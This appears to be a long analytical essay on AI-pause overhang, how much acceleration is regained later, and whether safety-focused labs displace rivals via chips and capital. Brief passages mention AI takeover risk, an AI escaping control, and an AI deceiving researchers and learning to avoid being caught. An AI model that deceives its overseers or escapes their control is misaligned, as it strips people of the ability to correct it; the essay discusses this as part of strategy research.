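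The LessWrong post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) challenges the assumption that hardware would keep improving at the same pace during a pause. Labs need hardware, methods, supporting software and a concentration of skilled people, and the post argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly all of them. Chipmakers would invest less in new designs and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. A sharp jump after a pause would be much less surprising if the pause held back only one of these inputs and the rest continued as before. The post was written in August 2023, during a shortage of AI chips, and takes that shortage as a sign that several bottlenecks would remain after a pause, regardless of what had accumulated during it.

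The author also considered how quickly labs would have to use up an overhang for safety researchers to lose time because of a pause. Suppose that without a pause the researchers would have had two years with increasingly powerful models before superhuman AI. If labs take two years or more to use up the overhang afterwards, the researchers lose none of that time and gain the length of the pause. They lose time only if labs use up the overhang within months or perhaps a year. The author thought this unlikely because much of the work has to happen in sequence.

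Stein-Perlman gives a similar reason for doubting full catch-up. A training run of 10^28 operations goes better if the lab has already done one of 10^27. Progress also speeds up further progress, because AI tools help with research, revenue pays for larger models, and impressive results attract staff. A lab that pauses loses some of these benefits. But unlike the LessWrong post, Stein-Perlman thinks much depends on whether a restriction ends suddenly. That could happen if a court struck it down, it had a fixed expiry date, or a foreign breakthrough frightened the government into dropping it.

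The argument about demand was stronger in 2023 than it is now that agents use so much computing power. If a government capped training but let people keep using existing models, companies would probably go on buying chips, and they could switch those chips to training when the cap ended. A ban on new data centres would reduce chip purchases, leaving fewer chips to switch. Whether progress catches up quickly therefore depends on the kind of pause.

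### Rebuilding the 32,000-fold jump

A reader replied in the comments on the LessWrong post that after a three-year pause, labs could do training runs effectively about 32,000 times larger than before. That figure is the product of a 64-fold gain from better hardware, a 64-fold gain from better algorithms and an 8-fold increase in spending. Better algorithms count toward effective size because they let the same chips train a stronger model.

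A factor of 64 over three years means fourfold growth every year, which is faster than chips improve. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) looks at the best Nvidia data-centre chip of each year from 2007 to 2025. Performance on the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI grew 68.7 per cent a year, and the price grew 22.7 per cent a year. Over three years that makes a chip 4.8 times as fast and 1.8 times as expensive, so a dollar buys about 2.6 times as much computation. At Belrose's rate, it would buy 2.3 times as much.

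Fourfold growth is close to the 4.1 times a year by which training runs have grown. But companies achieved that partly by spending more, which the reply includes as a separate factor of 8. If the 64 comes from the growth of training runs, the calculation includes spending twice. With the chip figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues, hardware and spending together give a factor of about 21 over three years, compared with 512 in the reply.

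Spending is the least certain factor. It could double every year during a pause if companies kept earning money from existing models. It could also stay flat or fall if investors feared the government would never lift the restriction, which is Heninger's point about enthusiasm.

The algorithm factor of 64 is better supported and is reasonable for three ordinary years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year, or 43 over three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives estimates based on Meta's Llama models that range from four to eight a year, with wide margins of error.

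Three years of pause might not be ordinary, though. By an earlier estimate, algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of that gain by training small models with and without the period's main innovations. They could account for less than a hundredfold improvement at small scale. The largest gains came from scale-dependent methods of the kind Davidson describes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. By extrapolating, the team attributed 88 per cent of the gains it could explain (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

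Much of what looks like the steady discovery of better algorithms may thus come from larger training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also finds that the most important advances tend to depend on scale, and that in a small model they did nothing or slightly hurt performance. If a pause stopped runs from growing, it would probably slow this kind of progress too. However, the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Researchers under a cap set at today's frontier could still run experiments many thousands of times larger, and would notice many improvements that don't show up in tiny models.

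A cap might even encourage better methods. In a discussion of *Cruxes for overhang*, one reader suggested that labs neglect radical gains in efficiency because buying more chips is easier. If labs could not use more chips, they might look harder for such gains, and some of what they found would also work at large scale. Stein-Perlman was sceptical because labs already have every reason to look. The reader answered that labs mostly look for small improvements that are likely to succeed.

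Algorithms could also catch up quickly once the pause ended. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on the computing power that labs use for experiments. In the simplest version of their equation, the efficiency of the best algorithms is proportional to all the experimental computation ever done. Suppose that the amount done each year has been quadrupling annually, then stays flat for three years. At the end of that period, algorithms are about 8 per cent as efficient as they would have been without the pause. If labs then immediately get all the chips they would otherwise have had, algorithms reach 77 per cent of the efficiency they would have had within a year, because under such rapid growth most of the experiments ever run are recent ones. This rebound depends on chips having been built during the pause.

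Training computation grows by a factor of 4.1 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3.5, so effective training runs become about 14 times larger each year, or roughly 3,000 times larger in three years without any pause. The reply's figure of 32,000 is about ten times that. Normal progress would reach 32,000 only under the highest of the Llama estimates, in which algorithmic efficiency grows eightfold a year, and in that case the reply's figure amounts to complete catch-up.

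The same rates give a rough estimate of s for a three-year pause. The estimates in the table assume that hardware keeps improving at its old pace and that labs use the whole jump at once, which biases all three rows towards catch-up.

| During the pause | Jump at the end | Normal growth recovered | Lasting delay | Implied s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending doubles yearly, algorithms keep their pace | 890 times | 2.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.15 |
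| Spending stands still, algorithms keep their pace | 110 times | 1.8 years | 1.2 years | 0.4 |
| Spending stands still, algorithms improve half as fast | 17 times | 1.1 years | 1.9 years | 0.65 |

The amount of catch-up varies widely, but every row shows some, which counts against the view that progress would simply resume where it left off. The first row depends on companies continuing to double their spending on a technology they aren't allowed to improve, which seems possible only if they can still sell what they have.

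### Export controls and followers

AI has never had a long general pause, but since October 2022 US export controls have restricted one country's access to one input, China's access to advanced chips. The US government tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, and Chinese labs adapted. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, and the controls may have pushed developers towards methods that need less computation.

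Second Thoughts estimates the resulting lag at about eight months, somewhat longer than the usual estimate of three to six, because Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in real use. It argues that the efficiency of Chinese labs has been exaggerated, since American labs have also been cutting the cost of a given level of ability about tenfold a year. The Chinese case therefore only weakly supports the idea that scarcity leads developers to find neglected methods. The comparison is also imperfect, because many Chinese data centres contain smuggled chips and Chinese developers use American models to generate training data.

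A follower can close a gap quickly by copying what the leader has already shown to work. After a worldwide pause there would be no leader to copy, and Second Thoughts suggests that Chinese progress might also slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. A small lag under export controls therefore shows that following is easy, but it is weaker evidence of how fast a whole field would recover.

The controls also have not ended, and a rebound would appear when they do. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best unrestricted chips outperform those affected countries may buy by a factor of 23.6, and that proposed changes could reduce this to 3.54. If the changes take full effect, Chinese labs will suddenly have legal access to chips more than six times as fast. How quickly they then gain on American labs would be a better test of hardware overhang than any in Heninger's collection.

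Two American companies have already shown that a sudden supply of chips is not enough to catch up quickly. Second Thoughts reported in May 2026 that xAI had built two gigantic data centres in record time but could not make good use of the first, and that Meta had spent billions of dollars without producing a leading general-purpose model. Both had hardware and money, and could study what their rivals had done. They seem to have lacked stable leadership and staff, which a long pause would also erode.

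### From a pause to one lab

The overhang offset is about one lab speeding up progress a little, while nearly all of this evidence is about stopping everybody. This difference partly supports the offset. If one lab did not exist, demand for chips would hardly change. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Investors would not conclude that governments were about to shut down the field, and students would not choose other careers. So Heninger's reasons for expecting no catch-up, and the argument that all inputs slow down together, mostly do not apply.

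But the sudden jump also disappears when only one lab is missing. During a pause, chips and ideas accumulate because nobody may use them, and they all become usable when the pause ends. When one lab is missing, its rivals keep using the chips and ideas they have, so little accumulates. They would make some of the missing lab's discoveries themselves, perhaps a few months later, and this can keep s below 1. This catch-up is much more gradual than the one critics of pauses fear, so a lab cannot claim credit for preventing a sudden jump.

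We also can't simply infer the effects of a speed-up from those of a delay. A pause discourages investment, whereas a lab that advances the field can attract money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, including money for chip factories. Studies of pauses can't measure that effect, but they can help establish which inputs keep improving when developers can't use them. Computation seems to keep getting cheaper, but developers gain experience with very large training runs only by doing them, so a lab that gives the field this experience early has probably brought later progress forward too.

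## Whether a later year is worth more than an earlier one

If s is below 1, only part of the time that a lab takes away now comes back later, so the trade is beneficial only if later time is sufficiently more valuable than earlier time.

Christiano gave numbers for this in February 2023, in a reply to Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, had criticised his essay on RLHF and argued that speeding up AI is obviously bad to anyone who thinks AGI has more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe. It also argued that people already have financial and social incentives to find reasons for speeding up AI, so anyone who proposes it should have to make an overwhelming case.

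Christiano answered that acceleration does less harm than it seems to. In his example, AI looks a year more advanced today than it otherwise would, but dangerous AI arrives only half a year sooner, because making chips, training researchers and building products still take time. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back later, and these balance out if later years are worth twice as much as present ones.

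### The break-even weight

The same arithmetic works for other values. For each year by which a lab brings present capabilities forward, the world loses one early year, and dangerous AI arrives s years sooner. The stretch between today's capabilities and dangerous AI is therefore 1 − s years longer than it would have been. If an early year counts as 1 and a late year as v, the net effect is

(1 − s)v − 1,

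which is zero when v = 1/(1 − s). The last two columns below give the net effect in early years.

| s | Late years gained | Break-even v | Net effect if v = 2 | Net effect if v = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.2 | +0.7 | +3.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | none | −1 | −1 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | none | −1.4 | −2 |

The break-even weight rises steeply as s approaches 1, from 10 when s is 0.9 to 20 when s is 0.95. Small disagreements about s can therefore reverse the answer. Someone who thinks a late year is worth four early ones should welcome acceleration if s is 0.7 but oppose it if s is 0.8.

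The weak form of the overhang argument holds even if the late time gained offsets only part of the loss. If s is 0.8 and v is 2, it offsets 40 per cent, and acceleration does 60 per cent of the harm it seems to do. In the bottom row, acceleration shortens the late period too, so a high v increases the harm. Christiano expects s to be above 1 for the supply of chips, which gives anyone who values late years highly an extra reason to oppose building chip factories early.

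### The exponential objection

If growth is purely exponential, s is 1 and none of the lost time is regained. The late period is exactly as long as before, so the trade isn't worthwhile for any value of v.

Commenters argued at length about this point under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. The post included a graph of two exponential curves, one of which got a small early boost and reached the first lethal AI much sooner. Conjecture took this to show that small advances have large consequences later.

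Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the boost in the graph was enormous, because it advanced the field by a third to a half of the time remaining before catastrophe. Another commenter noticed that the higher curve was about twice as high as the lower one when it reached the danger line, so the "small" boost was a doubling. If it brought AGI in 10 years instead of 15, it equaled five years of the whole field's work. That commenter thought it more realistic to shift the curve sideways, so that a small shift early on leads to an equally small shift later.

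Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to remind people of compounding. Its example was a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20 per cent a year to more than $12 billion after ten years. But the rest of the investment grows at the same rate. If total investment was $20 billion at the start, the discovery added 10 per cent, or about six months of growth. Ten years later the total is $136 billion instead of $124 billion, which is still 10 per cent more, or about six months ahead. Shah was right that compounding adds nothing on this model. A lab has shortened timelines by the time the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress.

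A commenter who worked at OpenAI agreed about exponentials but wondered whether Conjecture's claim might hold on a steeper curve, such as a hyperbola. On a hyperbola, a 10 per cent improvement does save more years if it comes early. But a lab that skips one year ahead still brings every later milestone forward by exactly one year, because the field carries on from a later point on the same curve. This is true of any model in which the speed of progress depends only on how advanced AI is. s can be below 1 only if progress also depends on something the lab moves forward by less than a year, such as chips or trained people. The exponential objection therefore counts against Christiano's half-year as well as Conjecture's graph.

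A commenter from AI Impacts had some data on AI and other technologies. If technologies follow a trend that depends only on the date, growth should slow after an unusually large advance until the trend catches up. If advances arrive at random and accumulate, growth should continue at its usual percentage rate. In the data, large advances did not seem to affect later growth, which suggests that s is close to 1. But the dataset was small, and the analysis was preliminary and not statistically rigorous. Most of the trends were also close to exponential, so the data could not show what happens when easy gains start to run out. The commenter still guessed that Christiano was right.

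### Reasons to value late years more

Researchers can learn more about dangerous AI from systems that resemble it. In his Astral Codex Ten post on OpenAI's plans, Alexander gave the example of someone working on alignment in the 1970s, who would have had only industrial robot arms to study and would have learned nothing useful. By 2023 researchers could study how to stop a chatbot from using bad words, but they still couldn't study how to stop an AGI from inventing superweapons. Christiano thinks most of the safety community's work is at most a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe, though he thinks the average difference is smaller. If v were 10, acceleration would be worthwhile whenever s was below 0.9.

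Later years may also be worth more because more people spend them preparing. Christiano expects spending on safety to rise sharply as the danger becomes more immediate, and other preparations to grow with it. In the same thread he guessed that bringing AI forward by a month does about ten times as much harm as a month of extra safety research does good, because the world also loses a month of all its other preparation. He thought this multiple had been much lower when hardly anyone was preparing, and would keep rising. Alexander describes a related hope, that an AI will do something frightening, such as killing a few people with a drone, early enough for governments to react. They might be able to do so with five years' warning but not with five months'.

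The third reason is help from AI itself. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, Shah compares AI that does alignment research to new staff. There is a lot of work to do, and he would like to hire people more competent than himself to do it. Hiring has the same main dangers, although he thinks they are more severe with AI. A recruit may be disruptive, or may produce work that looks good only because the manager can't judge it.

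If AI will eventually do most safety research, a year with such AI could be worth many years without it. How many depends on whether AI can speed up work that has to happen in sequence. Running more copies of an AI researcher doesn't help when each step has to wait for the one before, though an AI with better judgment about which experiments to try could take fewer steps. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes cases in which automated research leads to explosive growth, slower growth or no explosion, depending on how severe this limit is. The same limit applies to research that makes AI more powerful, so it may lengthen the late period as well as making each year less productive.

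### Work that has to happen in sequence

Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, argues that calendar time is the scarce resource. He imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, even if the acceleration somehow gets all 900 person-years of the parallel work done.

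In this example v is irrelevant, because a year near the end moves the slow pieces along as far as a year at the beginning. Only the total number of years matters. If a lab speeds up present AI by two years and s is 0.5, dangerous AI arrives in 25 years and the work is finished just in time. If s is any higher, dangerous AI arrives before the work is finished. Averaging a high v for experiments with a low v for theory does not help either, because alignment in this example needs both.

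Soares counts theoretical work on how minds pursue goals among the slow pieces. Getting the right concepts may require a new generation of researchers who grow up with a half-finished theory and see past its confusions, as he thinks happened in quantum physics. Observing how existing models behave is much easier to divide among researchers. He has also complained that alignment researchers don't "stack", because each talented newcomer tends to start in a new direction instead of finishing someone else's project.

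Christiano disagreed, saying that Soares had offered no real evidence that alignment research is more sequential than capabilities research. One reader pointed out that all the examples came from mathematics and theory, while engineering often speeds up greatly when a country assigns many more people to it in wartime. Another reader answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, since nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Putting slow research first is also difficult in practice, because researchers have to know which slow questions are worth decades of work, and they may learn that only from experiments on better systems.

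The field's history gives some support to each side. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and worked mostly on theory and toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, led much of the theoretical research and later said that this research had failed. Those years evidently produced little. But if the theory really takes 25 years, we should expect a few years of failure. The record is therefore better evidence that early years were worth little than that the slow work is unnecessary.

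In the discussion of Soares's post, another reader guessed that each doubling of the late period, the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence, could be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the future. On that estimate, stretching the period from one year to two does as much good as stretching it from four to eight, so an extra year is worth about four times as much in the faster takeoff. Someone replied that people will probably build superintelligence before they understand what it consists of, in which case there would be no late period to lengthen.

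### Leaving safety to the endgame

If v is high, people may be tempted to hurry towards the late years, or to postpone safety work until then. Byrnes (2023), in *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*, argues against both. He defines endgame safety as the work that people leave until the last moments before someone builds an AI powerful enough to escape control. He agrees that some of it is unavoidable, since nobody can check the source code of an AGI before it exists.

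But the endgame will come anyway. Byrnes compares hurrying towards it to having every alignment researcher hibernate for some years and then go back to work, which loses the work they could have done in those years. This is the case in which s is 1. Shah objected that hardly anyone holds such a view, and Byrnes added the more serious version, in which an earlier endgame is also longer because there is less spare computing power. He still considered that version fragile, because it depends on guessing which bottlenecks will matter and in what order. For example, Kaj Sotala had classed a better understanding of the brain as harmful because it would shorten the endgame. Byrnes replied that one could equally welcome it for making the endgame start sooner.

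He also doubts that endgame researchers will be as well placed as people assume. They will have better systems to study, but if they take too long, someone less careful will probably deploy AGI first. They can't train hundreds of new colleagues in a few weeks, and a field can take years to accept counterintuitive ideas. They may also see a failure without knowing how to fix it. If they catch an AI deceiving them, they may only teach it to avoid being caught, or they may conclude that the whole design is wrong when there is no time left to start again. These objections lower v most when the late period is short and rushed, which is also when an extra year is most valuable under the doubling estimate.

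One reader offered Byrnes a case for hurrying. Suppose that AI systems will soon do most research, and that three labs have the best ones, including Anthropic, which cares most about safety. If automation started now, about a third of automated research might go to safety. If it started two years later, after five more companies that care little about safety had reached the frontier, the share might fall to an eighth. Starting earlier would then give safety a larger share of the research, even if it meant losing some years of human research. The reader listed conditions for this to work, including that AI systems can produce new theoretical ideas and that people can trust them before anyone has solved alignment.

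Alexander's evidence about the early years comes from alignment researchers he spoke to in 2023. They told him that they already had as much work as they could handle with existing models. They said more advanced models would probably improve their work, though not overwhelmingly, and they would have preferred to understand the current generation before the next one came out. One of them thought the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. These were private conversations with an unknown number of people, but they suggest that v falls considerably once researchers have something useful to study.

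### Three conditions for spending time now

Alexander calls acceleration "burning timeline" and says it is worthwhile on three conditions: using up time now gains extra time later, a small amount of that later time is worth a large amount of present time, and everyone involved does what they are supposed to in between without failing at the last moment.

He was sceptical of all three. Careful developers were supposed to gain part of the extra time by building up a lead now and using it for safety work later, but the leads he had seen soon vanished. Within months, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had models comparable to OpenAI's, and small start-ups had matched its image generator, DALL-E. On the value of later time, he cited the researchers who already had plenty to work on. He also doubted whether companies that race now would behave responsibly when the stakes and profits were highest, and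 whether governments would respond sensibly to a crisis.

The break-even formula covers his first condition with s and his second with v, but it assumes that people will use the late time well. His third condition can be included by reducing v to allow for the chance that they won't. If late years are worth three early ones when people use them well and nothing when they don't, and the chance of good use is 60 per cent, the effective v is 1.8. With s at 0.5, this turns a gain of half a year per year of acceleration into a loss of a tenth of a year.

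### When acceleration stopped paying

The value of an early year depends on how early it is. Christiano thought in 2023 that faster progress had probably been good until around GPT-3, in 2020, and bad since then. He imagined that a world that built GPT-3 in 2010 might have reached the level of early 2023 in 2018, and that further scaling would then have been slower because the field had already used up the easy gains. He thought the public would have had longer to react, and researchers would have done more useful safety work.

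In that story, a ten-year head start shrinks to five years by the time AI reaches the level of 2023, which matches his estimate that s is about a half. The world gives up ten years in which it had almost nothing to study, but spends eight years instead of three between GPT-3 and the models of early 2023. The trade looks attractive because a year without anything like GPT-3 to study was worth so little. By 2023, researchers had models worth studying, so each lost year was worth more, and s was no lower.

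Conjecture agreed that there was such a turning point but put it at GPT-2, a year earlier. It thought that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had drawn the field into building ever larger general-purpose language models, when researchers might have settled on something safer, such as dividing problems among many small specialised systems. If so, the counterfactual GPT-3 of 2010 would have committed the field to a bad path ten years sooner, a harm that neither s nor v measures.

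Christiano was not confident about the date. He thought it fairly likely that he would later decide the acceleration of 2023 had been good after all, because really useful safety work might not begin until people had systems in which they could study the risks directly. He added that current progress could do serious net harm if catastrophically risky AI was very close.

### If the late years are now

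In November 2026 Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals while people are as powerless to stop them as an ordinary citizen is to stop the US military. He put the risk over the next year at closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). He saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down.

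If the valuable late years have already begun, there is no difference between an early year and a late year, so v is 1. The net effect of acceleration is then −s, a loss whenever s is above zero. Overhang reduction can still make the loss smaller, but there is little time left for it to take effect. For example, if dangerous AI is one year away and rivals would have taken two years to find a lab's improvements, later progress doesn't slow at all before the danger point.

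Nobody knows whether the late period has begun, but even a moderate chance changes the answer. Let q be the chance that it has, and suppose that in that case none of the lost time comes back. A month lost now is then worth v early months, and the expected effect per month of acceleration is

(1 − q)[(1 − s)v − 1] − qv.

If s is 0.5 and q is one third, v cancels out, and the loss is two thirds of an early month however valuable late time is. If q is higher, a higher v makes the loss larger. Christiano gives a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year, and the period when safety work is most valuable could easily begin before superintelligence arrives, so q is probably higher than one third. The belief that late years are especially valuable, which was the main reason for accelerating in 2010, is therefore a reason for slowing down in 2026.

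Christiano now wants labs to stop work on better algorithms, where he had thought the overhang discount was most favourable. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now." Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the proposal as a pause until security and alignment are good enough to continue. Christiano worries that a lab which waits until its AI is frighteningly capable will be unable to slow down, because someone could steal the system or the methods behind it, and he singles out theft by China. The lab could not then use its late months, which was Alexander's third doubt.

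Some leaders of AI companies have also moved towards supporting a slowdown. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and concluded that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. People still disagree about how a company would spend the extra time. Alexander recently argued against a lab pausing on its own. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that a lab could move its staff from capabilities to alignment and products, and resume training if no rival paused too.

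Christiano says the hope is that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while they are rapidly improving one another. If so, the best months for safety research are still ahead, and v could still be well above 1. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a year or two would be enough, even with AI doing much of the research. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. That is close to Soares's view that the total number of years matters most. Even if the best months are ahead, acceleration lengthens them only if s is below 1, and AI that speeds up its own development pushes s up.

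## How a careful lab might displace less careful ones

According to the overhang argument, a lab does bring present capabilities forward, but some of the lost time comes back later. According to "better us than them", the lab may not bring them forward much. This second argument depends on three premises: rivals would have done most of the lab's work anyway, the lab takes resources or market position that rivals would otherwise have had, and the leader affects how safely people build the decisive systems.

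The first premise, which is about the displacement fraction d, can be true without the second. Suppose a careful lab discovers a training method that a rival, using its own staff and chips, would have found three months later. Then d is high, but the rival has lost nothing and still competes alongside the careful lab. If the careful lab instead outbids the rival for a data centre, d is also high, and the rival has less to work with.

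### Who would carry on

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, defended the argument at length in July 2025 in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said people who object to his job think of AI as something like littering, where everyone would be better off if everyone stopped. He thinks this comparison explains almost nothing about AI, because too many people in the race don't want to slow down, don't believe in the risks or may not even care about them.

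Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would be delighted, since they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. The interviewer, Wiblin, asked whether the rivals would slow down at all. Karnofsky answered with a bigger thought experiment, in which everyone who shares his worries stays away from AI companies and from any work on capabilities. The remaining players would "snap up" all the capital and a lot of the talent. Progress would slow slightly, because the field would lose the people who work on capabilities only out of concern for safety. Karnofsky would like AI to move more slowly, but he thinks this trade would be bad on balance.

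Wiblin suggested the littering analogy fitted 2019 better, when there were few serious developers and their leaders were more anxious. Karnofsky agreed a mass exit would have slowed AI more ten years ago, though still only moderately. People worried about safety were the first to notice some of what AI could do, but he doubts others were far behind. If he is right, d has risen as more companies have become able to do the same work.

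He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, who co-founded the company. Wiblin put the family's stake in the company at tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the worry about bias legitimate and told listeners to judge his arguments instead of trusting him. That is hard to do for the part of his case that relies on what he has heard leading figures in AI say in different settings.

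Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), calling the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not build it, others will do so "nearly as fast". He adds that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to persuade them to stop.

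Amodei's claim about companies is more convincing than his claim about countries. He himself wants democracies to deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment, which he thinks could slow them by a few years and give democracies time to build more carefully. If that works, Chinese labs would replace the lost work much more slowly. He also doesn't show that China would reject a treaty that inspectors could enforce, and chip factories are hard to hide. A simple recipe supports only the first premise, because it makes rivals likely to reach the same results but doesn't mean that a careful lab takes anything away from them.

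In November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he feels worse about today's AI landscape when he imagines it without the company. But he warns that anyone who makes this comparison must also imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Many might be doing safety research at non-profits, in governments or at other labs. Ignoring that work makes the company look better than it is.

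Carlsmith adds that Anthropic may have absorbed too much of the safety community's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company. He still thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like. He also believes that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence now rest on the possibility that someone else will build it anyway, so for him the case for building it depends heavily on whether careful labs really do displace less careful ones.

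### Chips

A new buyer of chips pushes up their price. Chipmakers respond by making more, and other customers respond by buying less. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which production rises when the price rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which purchases fall, written here as a positive number. For a small increase in demand, the standard result is

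share that adds to total supply = e_s / (e_s + e_d)

and the rest comes from other buyers.

Suppose a lab wants chips equal to 6 per cent of the market, and e_d is 0.5. In the short run e_s might be only 0.1, because factories are already full. The price then rises by 10 per cent, chipmakers produce 1 per cent more, and other customers buy 5 per cent less. Five sixths of the lab's chips would otherwise have gone to other customers. Over several years chipmakers can build factories, so e_s might be 1. The price then rises by only 4 per cent, production grows by 4 per cent, and only a third of the lab's chips would otherwise have gone to other customers.

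These elasticities are illustrative, but the chip industry in 2026 has looked much more like the short-run case. *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, put demand for TSMC's most advanced production lines at about three times their capacity in May. Customers had booked one generation of chips through 2028, and a new factory takes two to four years or longer to build. Memory was scarce too. *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American regulators that it relies heavily on a few makers of chips and memory, mainly East Asian ones.

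The formula assumes that the price rises until supply meets demand. If a chipmaker has sold all it can produce and allocates its chips by contract instead, every chip one lab gets is one that another customer doesn't get, so displacement is complete until new factories open.

But when a careful lab buys chips, the customer who goes without may not be a rival lab. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, describes how AI's demand for fast memory has caused shortages across industries, and Huxiu cites forecasts that smartphone sales would shrink by 13 per cent this year. Small firms and universities also struggle to get computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power. If buyers cut back in proportion to their use, rival labs would give up at most about 40 chips in the short run, and about 17 in the long run,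 for every 100 that a careful lab buys. The real figures are probably lower, because the richest labs are the last to be priced out.

A careful lab therefore displaces others more if dangerous AI is close. An order placed a year before dangerous AI arrives mostly takes chips from someone else, while one placed five years before helps pay for factories. Howell warns that the present shortage could end in overcapacity. In that case, the careful lab's early purchases would have helped make chips cheap for everyone, including careless developers.

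### The Colossus 1 deal

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built to train its model Grok. The deal looked like an ideal case of displacement, because a lab that stresses safety was taking over the hardware of one that many people consider reckless. The year before, Wiblin had pointed out that one update had led Grok to call itself Hitler.

But xAI gave up less than it seemed to. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, had struggled with mismatched chips and with delays in the connections to its other data centres. Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026) adds that xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, which left a lot of capacity idle. If Anthropic had not rented it, another company might have. Google signed a deal for about 110,000 of SpaceX's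 processors a few weeks later. Anthropic may therefore have displaced Google rather than xAI.

The reverse happened in November. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the chip-rental market, reports that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23 per cent below the market rate. These chips already exist, so if one lab stops using them, others can rent them more cheaply. The lower rent also gives SpaceX less reason to buy more chips, which is the supply response in the formula.

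Rental prices for several other Nvidia chips have also fallen from their peaks this autumn. Parekh cites a JPMorgan forecast that shipments of AI chips will rise from 16.3 million this year to 23.3 million in 2027. If a glut follows, a careful lab that rents idle chips won't be taking them from anyone else, so the argument that it displaces less careful labs will be weaker than it was in the spring.

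### Capital

Investors can put money into AI that they would otherwise have put into property or government bonds, so a careful lab can raise money without taking it from its rivals. Many of the largest investors also back more than one lab. Google has invested in Anthropic while running Google DeepMind, and Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. An investor who owns part of one lab and buys part of another may be shifting money between them or adding to the total invested in AI, and we can't tell which from the purchase alone.

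The biggest rivals were not short of money this year. According to Huxiu's article on the chip shortage, five American technology companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. When chips are the bottleneck, extra money for a careful lab displaces rivals mainly by helping it outbid them for chips. Counting displaced capital and displaced chips separately in an estimate would therefore double-count much of the effect.

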